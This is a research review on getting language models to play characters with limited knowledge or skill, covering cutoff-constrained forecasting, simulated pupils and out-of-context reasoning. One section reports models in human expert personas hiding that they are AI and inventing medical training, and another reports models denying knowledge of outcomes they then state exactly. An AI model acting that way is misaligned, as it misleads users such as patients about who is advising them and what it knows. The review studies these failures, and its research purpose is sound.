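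In the factual and counterfactual tests, the model chose between two answers, and a success meant that it switched after the researchers added the cutoff. The semantic test is more lenient. A program compares each definition with the old and new meanings of the word and calculates

similarity to old / (similarity to old + similarity to new)

Even a small increase in this figure counts as a success. If the cutoff only caused random changes in wording, about half of the definitions would pass, so a 70% pass rate doesn't mean that 70% of the answers gave the old meaning.

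The low counterfactual score shows that a model can withhold a fact and still answer from its consequences. The COVID-19 pandemic moved the Olympics from 2020 to 2021. A model told that it has a 2018 cutoff may well avoid mentioning the pandemic, but it can still answer "2021" because it has also learned the date of the Games directly. To answer "2020", it has to recognize that the date depends on an event after the cutoff, then work out what people expected in 2018. The question mentions neither the pandemic nor the postponement, so it gives no cue that "2021" relies on information from after the cutoff.

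Results from models trained to reason before answering fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of the counterfactual questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5% to 20.1%. On the factual questions, where the model only has to retrieve an older answer, the difference was much smaller.

Some counterfactual questions have debatable answers. One question is how someone in 2021 would have predicted NVIDIA's share price in 2023. The expected answer is gradual growth, but many reasonable people could have predicted something else.

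### Making the model restate its cutoff

Asai, Lin and colleagues improved these results in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) by having the model write one or two short lines before its answer. Their full prompt works as follows.

1. State the cutoff, in the words of Gao and colleagues' first prompt.
2. Have the model write one sentence stating its own cutoff and restriction. Asai and colleagues call this Self-Recall.
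3. Have it write one sentence about events or facts relevant to the question, with their years, or say that nothing notable had happened by then. They call this Question-Recall.
4. Have it answer in a fixed format.

They tested each line alone and the two together in both orders. Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall usually did best. Each cell below gives the success rate with the cutoff instruction alone, then with Self-Recall and Question-Recall added in that order. For the counterfactual test, only answers that fit the cutoff count as successes, so switching to another wrong answer doesn't raise the rate.

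| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.1% → 80.3% | 68.5% → 68.8% | 39.0% → 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% → 74.3% | 66.8% → 71.1% | 50.5% → 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% → 78.8% | 66.6% → 68.3% | 61.6% → 70.2% |

In Llama and GPT-4o, most of the counterfactual gain came from the sentence about the cutoff, which on its own raised their scores to 53.2% and 64.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's counterfactual score from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up later events while reasoning. Prompting an ordinary model to reason is evidently not equivalent to using a model trained to reason.

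GPT-4o's starting score of 50.5% is far above the 14.4% that Gao and colleagues measured with the same instruction. Asai and colleagues offered four answers instead of two and kept only questions that every model got right without a cutoff. Their gains therefore can't be added to the earlier scores.

They also tested whether the gap between the cutoff and the event matters. They took 900 historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly and asked it whether each had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. With the plain instruction, Llama correctly said "No" 67.3% of the time when the cutoff fell in the year of the event, and 74.9% when it fell nine years earlier. A larger gap seems to make the limit slightly easier to follow. With both recall lines, the gap made little difference. The success rate was 91.0% at zero years and 89.2% at nine.

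In all of these reported trials, however, the right answer was "No", so a model that answered "No" to everything would have scored 100%. The test would be more convincing if it also included events from before the cutoff, to check that the model still recognised those.

The paper's example outputs also show that a model can state a cutoff and still use later knowledge. Asked to define "flash mob" with a 2003 cutoff, a model wrote that its knowledge was limited to before 2003, then gave the modern definition, including organisation by social media. Another example asked whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador, with a 2020 cutoff. Given the step-by-step prompt, the model described the June 2021 vote, said it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No". This output counts as a success because only the final answer is scored.

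### Forecasts that benefit from hindsight

In a forecasting test, the model's probabilities must be as uncertain as those of someone who doesn't know the outcome, so the right wording isn't enough. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how models forecast when told to act ignorant with how they forecast when they really didn't know the outcome. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, of which 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest.

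The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the older questions weren't much easier. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap between their scores on old and new questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because the training data covers elections and wars heavily.

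The models' written reasoning was a poor indicator of whether they had used knowledge from after the cutoff. When the researchers stated the cutoff and asked for written reasoning, more than 98% of that reasoning contained no explicit reference to later events, yet the models still did better on the older questions. The remaining gap was larger in reasoning models (0.097) than in the others (0.067), although their written reasoning contained slightly fewer such references.

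Even a weak memory of the outcome can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe leakage as a pull on the forecast:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

where w runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (full recall). The Brier score then shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². Suppose an event happened and the honest forecast was 40%. The honest score is 0.6² = 0.36. If w is one half, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09, so half of the leaked information gives three quarters of the benefit. In this model, a prompt that halved the pull of a fully remembered outcome would remove only a quarter of the distortion.

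Zhang and Stadie also give a reason to be careful with Li and colleagues' 52% remainder. A model legitimately has more background information about events near the end of its training data, which can produce a similar gap without leakage. Four of the five leading models Zhang and Stadie tested did better on older questions even when every question had resolved after their training ended. However, Li and colleagues found that two models' scores worsened sharply at their own, different cutoffs, which is harder to explain by a gradual loss of background knowledge. Leakage probably explains some of Li and colleagues' gap, but perhaps not all of it.

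Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, separately measured how a past date in the prompt affects models' self-reports and their accuracy. They asked models to pick the correct values of US economic statistics, share prices and interest rate decisions, and to label each answer as something they already knew or as a prediction. In one version, the prompt began by telling the model to assume that it was the last day of the month before and to answer as it would have on that date. Each cell gives the figure without the date, then with it. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

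| Model | Claimed to know the outcome | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

When told the date, three of the four models almost stopped claiming to know the answers, but their accuracy didn't change. GPT-5, told that it was the end of December 2020, said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the exact figure, $55.51, from four options. The denial may still be true, since a model can favour the right option without being confident in it. But an analyst who counted the answer as a forecast would overestimate the model's ability to forecast.

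This result looks more pessimistic than Gao and colleagues' 82.5% on factual questions. Their questions had an older answer for the model to fall back on, which next month's share price does not. They also instructed the model to disregard anything it had learned since, whereas the one-line date came with no instruction to ignore what it knew.

### Rules for a forecasting test

The safest method is to use only questions that resolved after the training data of every model tested ended, as Li and colleagues recommend. Developers' stated cutoffs are a reasonable starting point, but testing the model on dated facts from the same field is also worthwhile. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on Qian and colleagues' questions fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Relying on the stated date would have been cautious in that case, but DeepSeek-V3.2 has no published cutoff.

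Another option is to use a model whose training data really does stop early. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each on data ending in a different year from 2013 to 2024. These models are very small, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). When Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version, it did little better than chance even on facts from before its cutoff.

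If the test has to use older events, the prompt should state the cutoff, explicitly forbid later knowledge and include the two recall lines. The position of the date may also matter. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked models about Vietnamese provinces that merged in 2025, and most models gave fewer outdated answers when the current date was in the question instead of the system prompt. The date in that test was meant to elicit newer knowledge rather than exclude it, so the result may not apply to a cutoff, but it is a reason to try both positions.

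The analyst then needs a check that doesn't rely on what the model says it knows. Discarding every answer the model claims to know isn't enough. When Qian and colleagues did this with GPT-5, it was still right about 75% of the remaining facts from the period its training covered, compared with 33% of later ones. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a more direct test, which gives the model only a company and a date and asks which way the outcome went. Because the model has no news to reason from, a confident answer suggests that it remembers the outcome. To estimate how much leakage inflates a score, Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a jump exactly at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes.

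When the prompt and the checks aren't enough, the analyst can remove identifying details from the questions. The procedure in *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) replaces names with codes such as "Company_042" and compares the results with an unblinded run. The paper warns that other details can still reveal the identity. For example, a 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer is enough to identify the gene KRAS. The analyst can then ask a model to guess the company, industry and date from the masked text, as described in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025). If the model succeeds, the text needs more masking.

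Masking can make a question unanswerable. This happened to a question about solar eclipses in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) after a program replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with codes. Masking may also make little difference. *SocietyBench* (2026) disguises the names and dates in five real news stories, and restoring them changed the models' calibration score by only one point on average. Memory may have contributed little to those forecasts, or the models may have recognised the stories anyway, since one of them, a dispute over banning a Chinese-owned video app, is fairly easy to identify.

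### Rules for a simulated survey

A survey designer who wants a persona not to know a product should name the product in the prompt and say that the persona doesn't know it. Personas given only a profile still claimed to recognise about one in seven favourable items, and the explicit sentence probably also reduces the effect of the model's knowledge on ratings. Asking the persona whether it knows the product can catch a prompt that has failed completely, but a "no" doesn't show that the model's knowledge had no effect on the ratings.

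To check the ratings, the designer can confirm that the model doesn't claim to recognise the invented twins, add them to the questionnaire, and compare their ratings with those of the real items. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* recommends making this comparison separately for each type of question, because opposite effects can cancel out in an overall average. Using several twins per item would make the check less dependent on how one made-up name sounds. If the survey will inform a real decision, the designer also needs answers from some people who don't know the product, because only their answers can show what the ratings should be.

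The real name is often unnecessary. If the respondent is supposed to know only what is on the package, the designer can put that text in the prompt under an invented name. The model is then less likely to draw on the product's reputation, although a detailed description could still identify the product. This won't work if the survey is about the name itself or if some respondents are supposed to know the brand. In those surveys, the designer has to keep the real name, state what each persona knows, and use the twins to estimate how much the model's own knowledge affects the results.

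## Playing a character who can do less, or claims to be someone else

A character may lack only one fact that the model has, such as a survey respondent who has never heard of a product, but a ten-year-old taking a reading test lacks thousands and also remembers and reasons less well than the model. A prompt can't list all these differences, so its writer usually names a grade or a job and leaves the model to infer what such a person can and can't do.

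### Why a character's skill is harder to imitate than its voice

Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model plays a role by continuing the text as the described person would. If so, a child's voice is fairly easy to produce, because short sentences and simple words suit almost any answer. A child's level of skill is harder to imitate because it varies from question to question. The model has to work out which questions the child would get wrong and what she would answer instead, even though its training favours the correct answer.

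Early experiments showed that playing a role can affect how well a model performs as well as how it writes. Salewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that models answered questions about a subject better when impersonating an expert in that subject than when impersonating an expert in another. In 2024, Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six solving puzzles about other people's false beliefs. As the stated age rose, the answers became more accurate and the language more complex, although GPT-4 was too accurate for the child's age under some prompts. Gupta and colleagues showed the same year that a model can infer a character's limits from stereotypes. Models that rejected a stereotype when asked about it directly still scored lower on reasoning tests when they played a member of the stereotyped group.

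Asking for a "typical" pupil adds a statistical problem. Suppose 70% of pupils answer a question with two options correctly. The most likely answer for a typical pupil is then the correct one, so a model that always gave the most likely answer to such questions would score 100%. To match the pupils, it has to give the wrong answer 30% of the time. Many developers also run models at a *temperature* below 1, a setting that makes likely answers even likelier. At a temperature of 0.7, a model that had the pupils' probabilities exactly right would still answer correctly too often:

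0.7^(1/0.7) / (0.7^(1/0.7) + 0.3^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.77

### A reading test with real pupils for comparison

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils chose texts from random pairs and answered multiple-choice, true-or-false and checkbox questions, all of which a program could mark. A checkbox answer counted as correct only if the pupil got every box right. The full set has 156 texts and 750 questions.

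The researchers split the pupils in half, keeping each class together. The models had to match the first half, and comparing it with the second half shows how much two groups of real children differ. For each of the 1,198 pupils in the first half, a model answered the same questions the pupil had answered.

The prompt contained a text, a question, and an instruction to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway would. It also included the sentence "The student may not always answer correctly," so the high scores below can't be explained by a failure to mention mistakes. The last column shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each group's distribution of individual scores and that of the target pupils, which is 0 when the two are identical.

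| Group | Mean accuracy | Difference in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Target pupils | 0.687 | – |
| Other half of the pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.958 | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.966 | 0.679 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 |

The example above suggests that running the models at a temperature of 0.7 can explain only a small part of the excess. Language doesn't explain it either. When the researchers translated the whole prompt into Norwegian, accuracy fell by only 0.003 in each of the two models they tested.

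Part of the mismatch in spread comes from the design, because the prompt asked for the same typical fifth-grader every time, while the real pupils came from three grades and differed in ability. Even a perfect imitation of one average pupil would produce scores that vary too little. Random guessing matches the pupils' spread better than any model does, but its average is further from the pupils' average, so a better spread isn't enough to show that a simulation is realistic. The models fail more clearly on average accuracy, which differed from the pupils' by 27 to 30 points for every model tested.

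### Taking the text away

Balog and Bakken then replaced the request to act less able with a two-step method that limits the information available to the model.

1. The model reads the text and writes down a small number of facts from it, without answering anything.
2. The software removes the text. The model answers the question as a fifth-grader, using only those facts.

In the single-pass reading version, the model chooses up to four facts before it sees the question. In the targeted scanning version, it chooses up to two after seeing the question. The researchers took these limits from psychology instead of adjusting them to fit the pupils' scores. One well-known estimate is that adults can hold about four items in working memory.

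Removing the text limits the model's access instead of its skill, and this limit is real because the model can't look anything up. This table shows the difference from the pupils' mean accuracy in percentage points. The two halves of the real pupil group differed by 2.6 points.

| Model | Instruction only | Two facts, question seen | Four facts, question not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 23.8 | 3.7 |
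| Mixtral-8x22B | 26.9 | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 22.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 23.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 29.8 | 28.1 | 9.1 |

The limit has almost no effect if the model sees the question first. Of the 750 questions, 668 ask the reader to find information in the text, and a capable model can write down the fact that answers the question.

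The memory limit brings the number of errors closer to the real pupils', but it doesn't put most of those errors on the same questions. The correlation between question difficulties was 0.895 for the two groups of real pupils. Between real and simulated pupils, it was 0.22 to 0.38 with four facts and 0.29 to 0.46 with two. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than questions with several checkboxes, which the pupils also found hardest.

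Balog and Bakken also tested whether simpler methods would work as well on Llama and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. One prompt told the model that it was a below-average reader who gets about 65–70% of questions right. This had almost no effect on Llama, whose distance from the pupils' average fell only from 27.9 to 27.7 points. Gemini's fell from 28.5 to 7.3, and its errors matched the pupils' slightly better than they did with the four-fact memory.

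Another control changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched. The researchers say that this fails to reproduce the pupils' scores, but the spread was almost as close as with the four-fact memory (0.102 against 0.093 for Llama, and 0.093 against 0.086 for Gemini), so anyone who checked only the distribution of total scores could easily have accepted the random errors. When the questions were grouped by difficulty, the success rates within the groups were off by 0.130 on average with random errors, but by only about 0.07 with the memory limit.

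The choice of facts mattered little. When the model listed twelve and the software kept four at random, the results were about as good as when the model chose the four itself. The researchers conclude only that restricting the amount of information makes the results more like the pupils'. They don't claim that the model reads as a child does. A real ten-year-old may misremember a fact or miss the point of the text, while the model copies its few facts accurately.

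### Naming a grade, or asking for that grade's mistakes

Most writers can't remove what a character shouldn't know, especially in a subject like maths, where the skill is in the network rather than in a text, so they have to rely on wording. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tried three prompts on eleven models, using 489 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment of grades 4, 8 and 12.

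- The minimal prompt says only that the model is an average student in a given grade.
- A longer version adds that its reasoning, knowledge and tendency to make different kinds of mistakes should reflect the grade.
- The most detailed version tells the model to consider whether an average student would be likely to get the question right. If so, the model should answer correctly. If not, it should give the wrong answer that such a student would most likely choose.

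To compare the models with students, the researchers used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, estimated from the share of students who got it right, and θ is the ability of whoever is answering. The average student has θ = 0, the 50th percentile, so a model that played the average student perfectly would score 50. These are some of the percentiles for grade 4. The paper doesn't say which of the three prompts produced the "with grade" figures.

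| Model | Maths, no role | Maths, with grade | Reading, no role | Reading, with grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

Telling the models what grade they were in brought them closer to the 50th percentile on average, in both subjects and all three grades. The effect on individual models was unpredictable. o3-Mini hardly changed, while Qwen fell almost to the level of random choice, which would put it at percentile 4.1 in reading. Two models trained on teaching material were no more realistic than the rest. All eleven models are old by now, but Balog and Bakken's results with GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

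According to Srivatsa and colleagues, the most detailed prompt changed the scores most, but it didn't always bring them closest to the average student's. Its wording could be part of the reason, because a model that followed it perfectly would get a question right whenever most students would, and wrong otherwise. On a test with 70 questions that 60% of students get right and 30 that 40% get right, the average student answers 54 correctly, but this model would answer 70 correctly. Every copy of this simulated student would also miss the same 30 questions. Asking the model to estimate the share of students who would get each question right, then having ordinary software draw a right or wrong answer with that probability, would avoid both problems, though the researchers didn't try this.

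### Profiles that spell out the mistakes

A profile can go further and specify exactly how a pupil goes wrong. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use to practise asking about a child's thinking. One of them, a third-grader called Raphael, has worked out that 325 − 74 = 351. In each column, he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, whichever number it belongs to. For two numbers with the digits abc and def, his answer has the digits

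|a − d|, |b − e|, |c − f|

According to the profile, he also doesn't understand borrowing, doesn't learn it if the teacher explains it, and returns to his own method on the next problem. Unlike "You are a third-grader", this explicit description lets a reader predict his particular wrong answer whenever subtracting from a number above 20 requires borrowing.

The model still broke character. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, it correctly answered 295, whereas Raphael's method gives 315. The researchers call this *competence leakage*, and distinguish leaked knowledge from leaked awareness of a mistake. In an example of leaked awareness, Raphael says he went wrong "by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time", which a child with the misconception couldn't say.

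Xu and colleagues analysed 488 violations in 130 conversations from three such exercises. Leaked knowledge accounted for 66.9% of the violations in Raphael's exercise and 55.4% in a science exercise, but only 36.5% in a first-grade addition exercise. Leaked awareness was less common, at 8% to 12%. These figures don't measure how often simulated pupils break character, because the researchers selected conversations that contained at least one violation.

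They then took the moments when a pupil had shown too much competence and asked models the same question again, always with the same profile. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which produced the original conversations in these two exercises, broke the profile again.

| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, inside the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
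| The earlier conversation, as separate turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the conversation, with its own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Four of the five model set-ups had their lowest violation rate when they received the question alone, so a developer who tests a character with isolated questions may get an overly favourable result. More capable models generally kept to the profile better. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason at length slightly reduced violations on isolated questions but made them more common in conversation.

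The size of the difference is uncertain. All the cases came from conversations in which the pupil had already failed, so a high rate in the same conversation is expected. Some of the replayed conversations may also have contained earlier slips that the model could imitate, which would fit the lower rate when it wrote its own replies. Four models did most of the marking, and all four knew that the original reply had broken the profile and why. One of them, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested. People checked about 200 replies on which most of the four models agreed, and they agreed with 81% of the verdicts.

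### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the general difficulty the *competence paradox*. Developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct itself, then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expert knowledge keeps affecting how it plays a novice.

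They set three requirements for a simulated student. First, it should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. Second, its mistakes should follow from its stated limits and stay stable when someone rephrases the problem or keeps talking to it. Third, it should perform at its supposed level on everything else, without expert shortcuts or random noise. Raphael's 295 violates the first requirement, and the randomly altered reading answers violate the second.

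To make these requirements testable, Yuan and colleagues want developers to declare what the student knows and can use at a given moment, what causes its errors, and whether and how this changes with teaching. They grade declarations from E0, where the developer specifies nothing, to E4, where the developer fits the student's knowledge and learning to data from real people. The instruction "Act like a fifth-grader" is close to E0. Raphael's profile is roughly E3, which requires an explicit and stable model of the misconceptions.

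The paper reports no experiment, and its argument may overstate the role of excess knowledge. As it acknowledges, human experts can pretend not to understand something to make a student explain it. A good teacher can play Raphael for hours and still know how to borrow. The model seems to lack the teacher's ability to keep applying Raphael's method reliably when the right answer is obvious. Three recent projects try to give models this ability by means other than a better prompt.

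**Training on a student's own answers.** In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on many students' records, then fine-tuned it further on one student's records, repeating the second stage to build simulators of 60 students. They measured how well each simulator matched its student's answers to new problems and how often it reached the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. Each cell shows the score for GPT-5.4 prompted with the student's profile, followed by the score for the trained simulators.

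| Subject | Match with the student's own answers | Correct after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| English as a second language | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.71 → 0.92 |

The improvement in matching students is large only in chess, where each simulator had about 1,000 training records from its player, compared with 153 for each maths simulator and 73 for each English one. GPT-5.4 may also be weak at chess, so poor role-play may not explain all of that gap.

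The second measure has a more basic problem for anyone writing a limited character, because a simulator scores well by accepting the tutor's correction, whether or not the real student would have. Raphael would score zero for keeping his misconception, even though his profile requires it. Yang and colleagues want simulators that can train AI tutors, and a student who never responds would be useless for that. But a simulated pupil who accepts 92% of corrections could make a mediocre tutor seem excellent.

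**Training on lists of errors.** Schools often can't share real answers. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, had a model write wrong solutions of two kinds instead. In a conceptual error, the student misunderstands a principle but may calculate correctly. In a procedural error, the student understands the principle but carries out a step wrongly. They trained a weak model on these solutions and blended it with a strong one. At every token, the software combines the two models' scores:

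blended score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

Suppose that the strong model gives the right answer a score of 4 and Raphael's answer 0, while the weak model gives them 0 and 2. When these scores are converted into probabilities, the strong model is right 98% of the time and the weak one 12%. With p = 0.5, the blended scores are 2 and 1, and the simulated student is right 73% of the time. With p = 1/3, the student is right half the time.

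To simulate a class with known marks, a developer runs the same test at many values of p and keeps the values whose results match those marks. Liu and colleagues report that this method reproduced students' answers and question difficulty better than prompting did. A developer can adjust a number like p much more finely than an adjective like "below-average", but p sets only the level of skill. The errors are realistic only if the made-up solutions resemble students' real ones. The developer also needs access to both models' scores, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

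**Adding a supervising model.** Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, blame the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A raw predictor has learned from many kinds of people and can write in any of their voices, while assistant training favours one consistent voice. In their experiments, raw models also predicted people's next replies in a conversation better than their assistant versions did. But raw models sometimes drift off topic, so the researchers had one write several possible replies and an assistant model choose among them. The assistant model can't rewrite the replies, so its own voice stays out of the result.

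This combination gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their tests, but those tests covered realistic conversation rather than low skill. A developer could adapt it by asking the supervisor to reject any reply that breaks the character's profile. This would work only if the supervisor noticed violations and the raw model produced at least one suitable mistake to choose from.

### Experts who seem to be human

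Other characters claim more than the model has. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen open-weight models prompts that assigned them human careers, such as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centres. The prompts did not explicitly instruct the models to hide that they were AI systems, but the models could infer that instruction from the biography.

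In each conversation, the speaker answered four questions about how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned, what their limits were, and how they could justify relying on their own judgement. None of the questions directly asked whether the speaker was an AI. Another model checked each answer for disclosure. An answer counted as disclosure if the speaker mentioned being an AI, described their training as a model, or denied having human experience, even if they otherwise stayed in character.

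| Prompt | Answers that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No system prompt | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The average disclosure rate across the four professions was 36.2%. On the first question, about how they had acquired their knowledge, models playing the neurosurgeon disclosed only 3.8% of the time, and those playing the financial adviser 35.4%. Some models described medical school and surgical residencies that never happened. Responses to the two neutral prompts show that the models could give a truthful account, so these are failures of self-report, not of capability. The number of parameters poorly predicted which models would disclose.

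Diep tested only one prompt per profession, and the financial adviser's biography was less impressive, mentioning only hundreds of clients, so the figures don't show that neurosurgery itself causes more concealment than finance. The percentages also count answers rather than conversations, so a model that had already called itself an AI would count as not disclosing in its next answer if it didn't say so again.

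In a separate experiment, Diep tried to restore disclosure while keeping the neurosurgeon role. With the original prompt, 22.7% of answers disclosed. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%. The more specific "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, though the effect varied between models. A third of the answers still contained no disclosure, perhaps because some models didn't treat "How did you acquire your knowledge?" as a question about their true nature.

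A novelist's readers know that they are reading fiction, but a patient using a medical service can't see the system prompt and may trust the advice because of the surgeon's 25 years. A developer can usually get an expert tone without the biography by writing, for example, "Answer as precisely as a specialist would. You are an AI system and have no clinical experience." Diep didn't try this wording, so it needs testing.

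### Writing and checking a limited character

The evidence supports the following procedure, although nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Decide what has to be realistic. A character in a story may need only the voice. A simulated class needs the right number of errors on the right questions, and a pupil for teacher training needs one misconception that survives a long conversation.
2. Write down what the character can do, what it can't, and the method that leads to its mistakes. Include worked examples with their wrong answers. "Bad at subtraction" leaves the model to invent the errors.
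3. Say what the character does at the limit, such as using its own method or answering "I don't know". Such instructions worked better than descriptions in the school-exam benchmark.
4. Take away whatever the character shouldn't have, if possible. Remove the text after a first reading, or disconnect a calculator. If a single fact is at stake, name it and say that the character has never heard of it.
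5. Say whether the character can learn during the conversation, and how it reacts to hints and corrections.
6. Say what the model should answer if a user sincerely asks who is speaking or where its knowledge comes from. Test this with indirect questions as well as "Are you an AI?"
7. Prepare tasks that the character should manage and tasks that it shouldn't. Run them with and without the character, both as single questions and late in a conversation in which someone has been giving hints. If the character stands for a real group, compare the results with answers from that group, question by question.

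The replies should be scored on what they get right or wrong, separately from how they sound. A suitable test for Raphael is 412 − 38, where the correct answer is 374 and his method gives 426.

| Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "426." | The character is following its profile |
| "374." | An expert shortcut |
| "391." | A random error that the profile doesn't predict |
| "I always get mixed up with borrowing. It's 374." | A limit announced but not shown |

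The last reply is the easiest to miss because it sounds the most like a struggling child. The test also needs problems like 468 − 35, which require no borrowing, so Raphael's method gives the correct answer. If he gets those wrong, the prompt has made him too weak. A single reply isn't enough to tell whether he 's using the method or made a lucky guess. On 20 three-digit problems that require borrowing, his method should produce 20 particular wrong answers, so a character that gives 18 of them is far more faithful than one that just gets 18 problems wrong.

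## Teaching a model facts about itself through written documents

A character profile affects a model only while it is in the prompt, but a sentence in a training document can affect every later conversation. Suppose the training data for a model called Heron includes articles with the sentence "Heron cannot read French." Later, a user gives Heron a French letter, and nothing in the prompt mentions the articles. If the articles still affect the reply, the model is doing *out-of-context reasoning*, which means acting on or inferring from facts that were in its training data but are not in the prompt.

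The articles can limit Heron's performance only if the model retains the fact, treats "Heron" as a name for itself, and behaves accordingly. Experiments with invented chatbots suggest that a model can learn to recite a description long before it starts to behave as described.

### A chatbot described as answering in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, wrote descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training texts described these habits but gave no examples of them. Each test prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question for it, but no mention of its habit.

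In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each description. The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring. They then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin.", and training on these instead of the copies raised the success rate to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots behaving as described raised it further, but only when combined with the paraphrases.

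A model that imitated one of the seven chatbots perfectly and none of the others would score about 14%, so the 17% could come mostly from imitating one or two of them. GPT-3 is also old, and larger models did better than smaller ones, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The benefit of varied wording has held up better, because later work on newer models found a similar effect.

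Reciting a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state each chatbot's habit when the question used unfamiliar wording. Heron might likewise output "Heron cannot read French" whenever asked, and still translate the letter. Word order in a description can matter too. After training on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model didn't give Smith's name when completing a sentence about who the mayor was. Berglund and colleagues therefore suggest using training texts that mention the linked items in different orders.

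In a harder version of the test, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". Some training documents linked Latent, an invented company, to Pangolin, and others linked Pangolin to German, but none contained both facts. The model had to combine the two facts to answer "What's the weather like today?" in German. The best model averaged 9% across the chatbots, although GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German under one version of the prompt.

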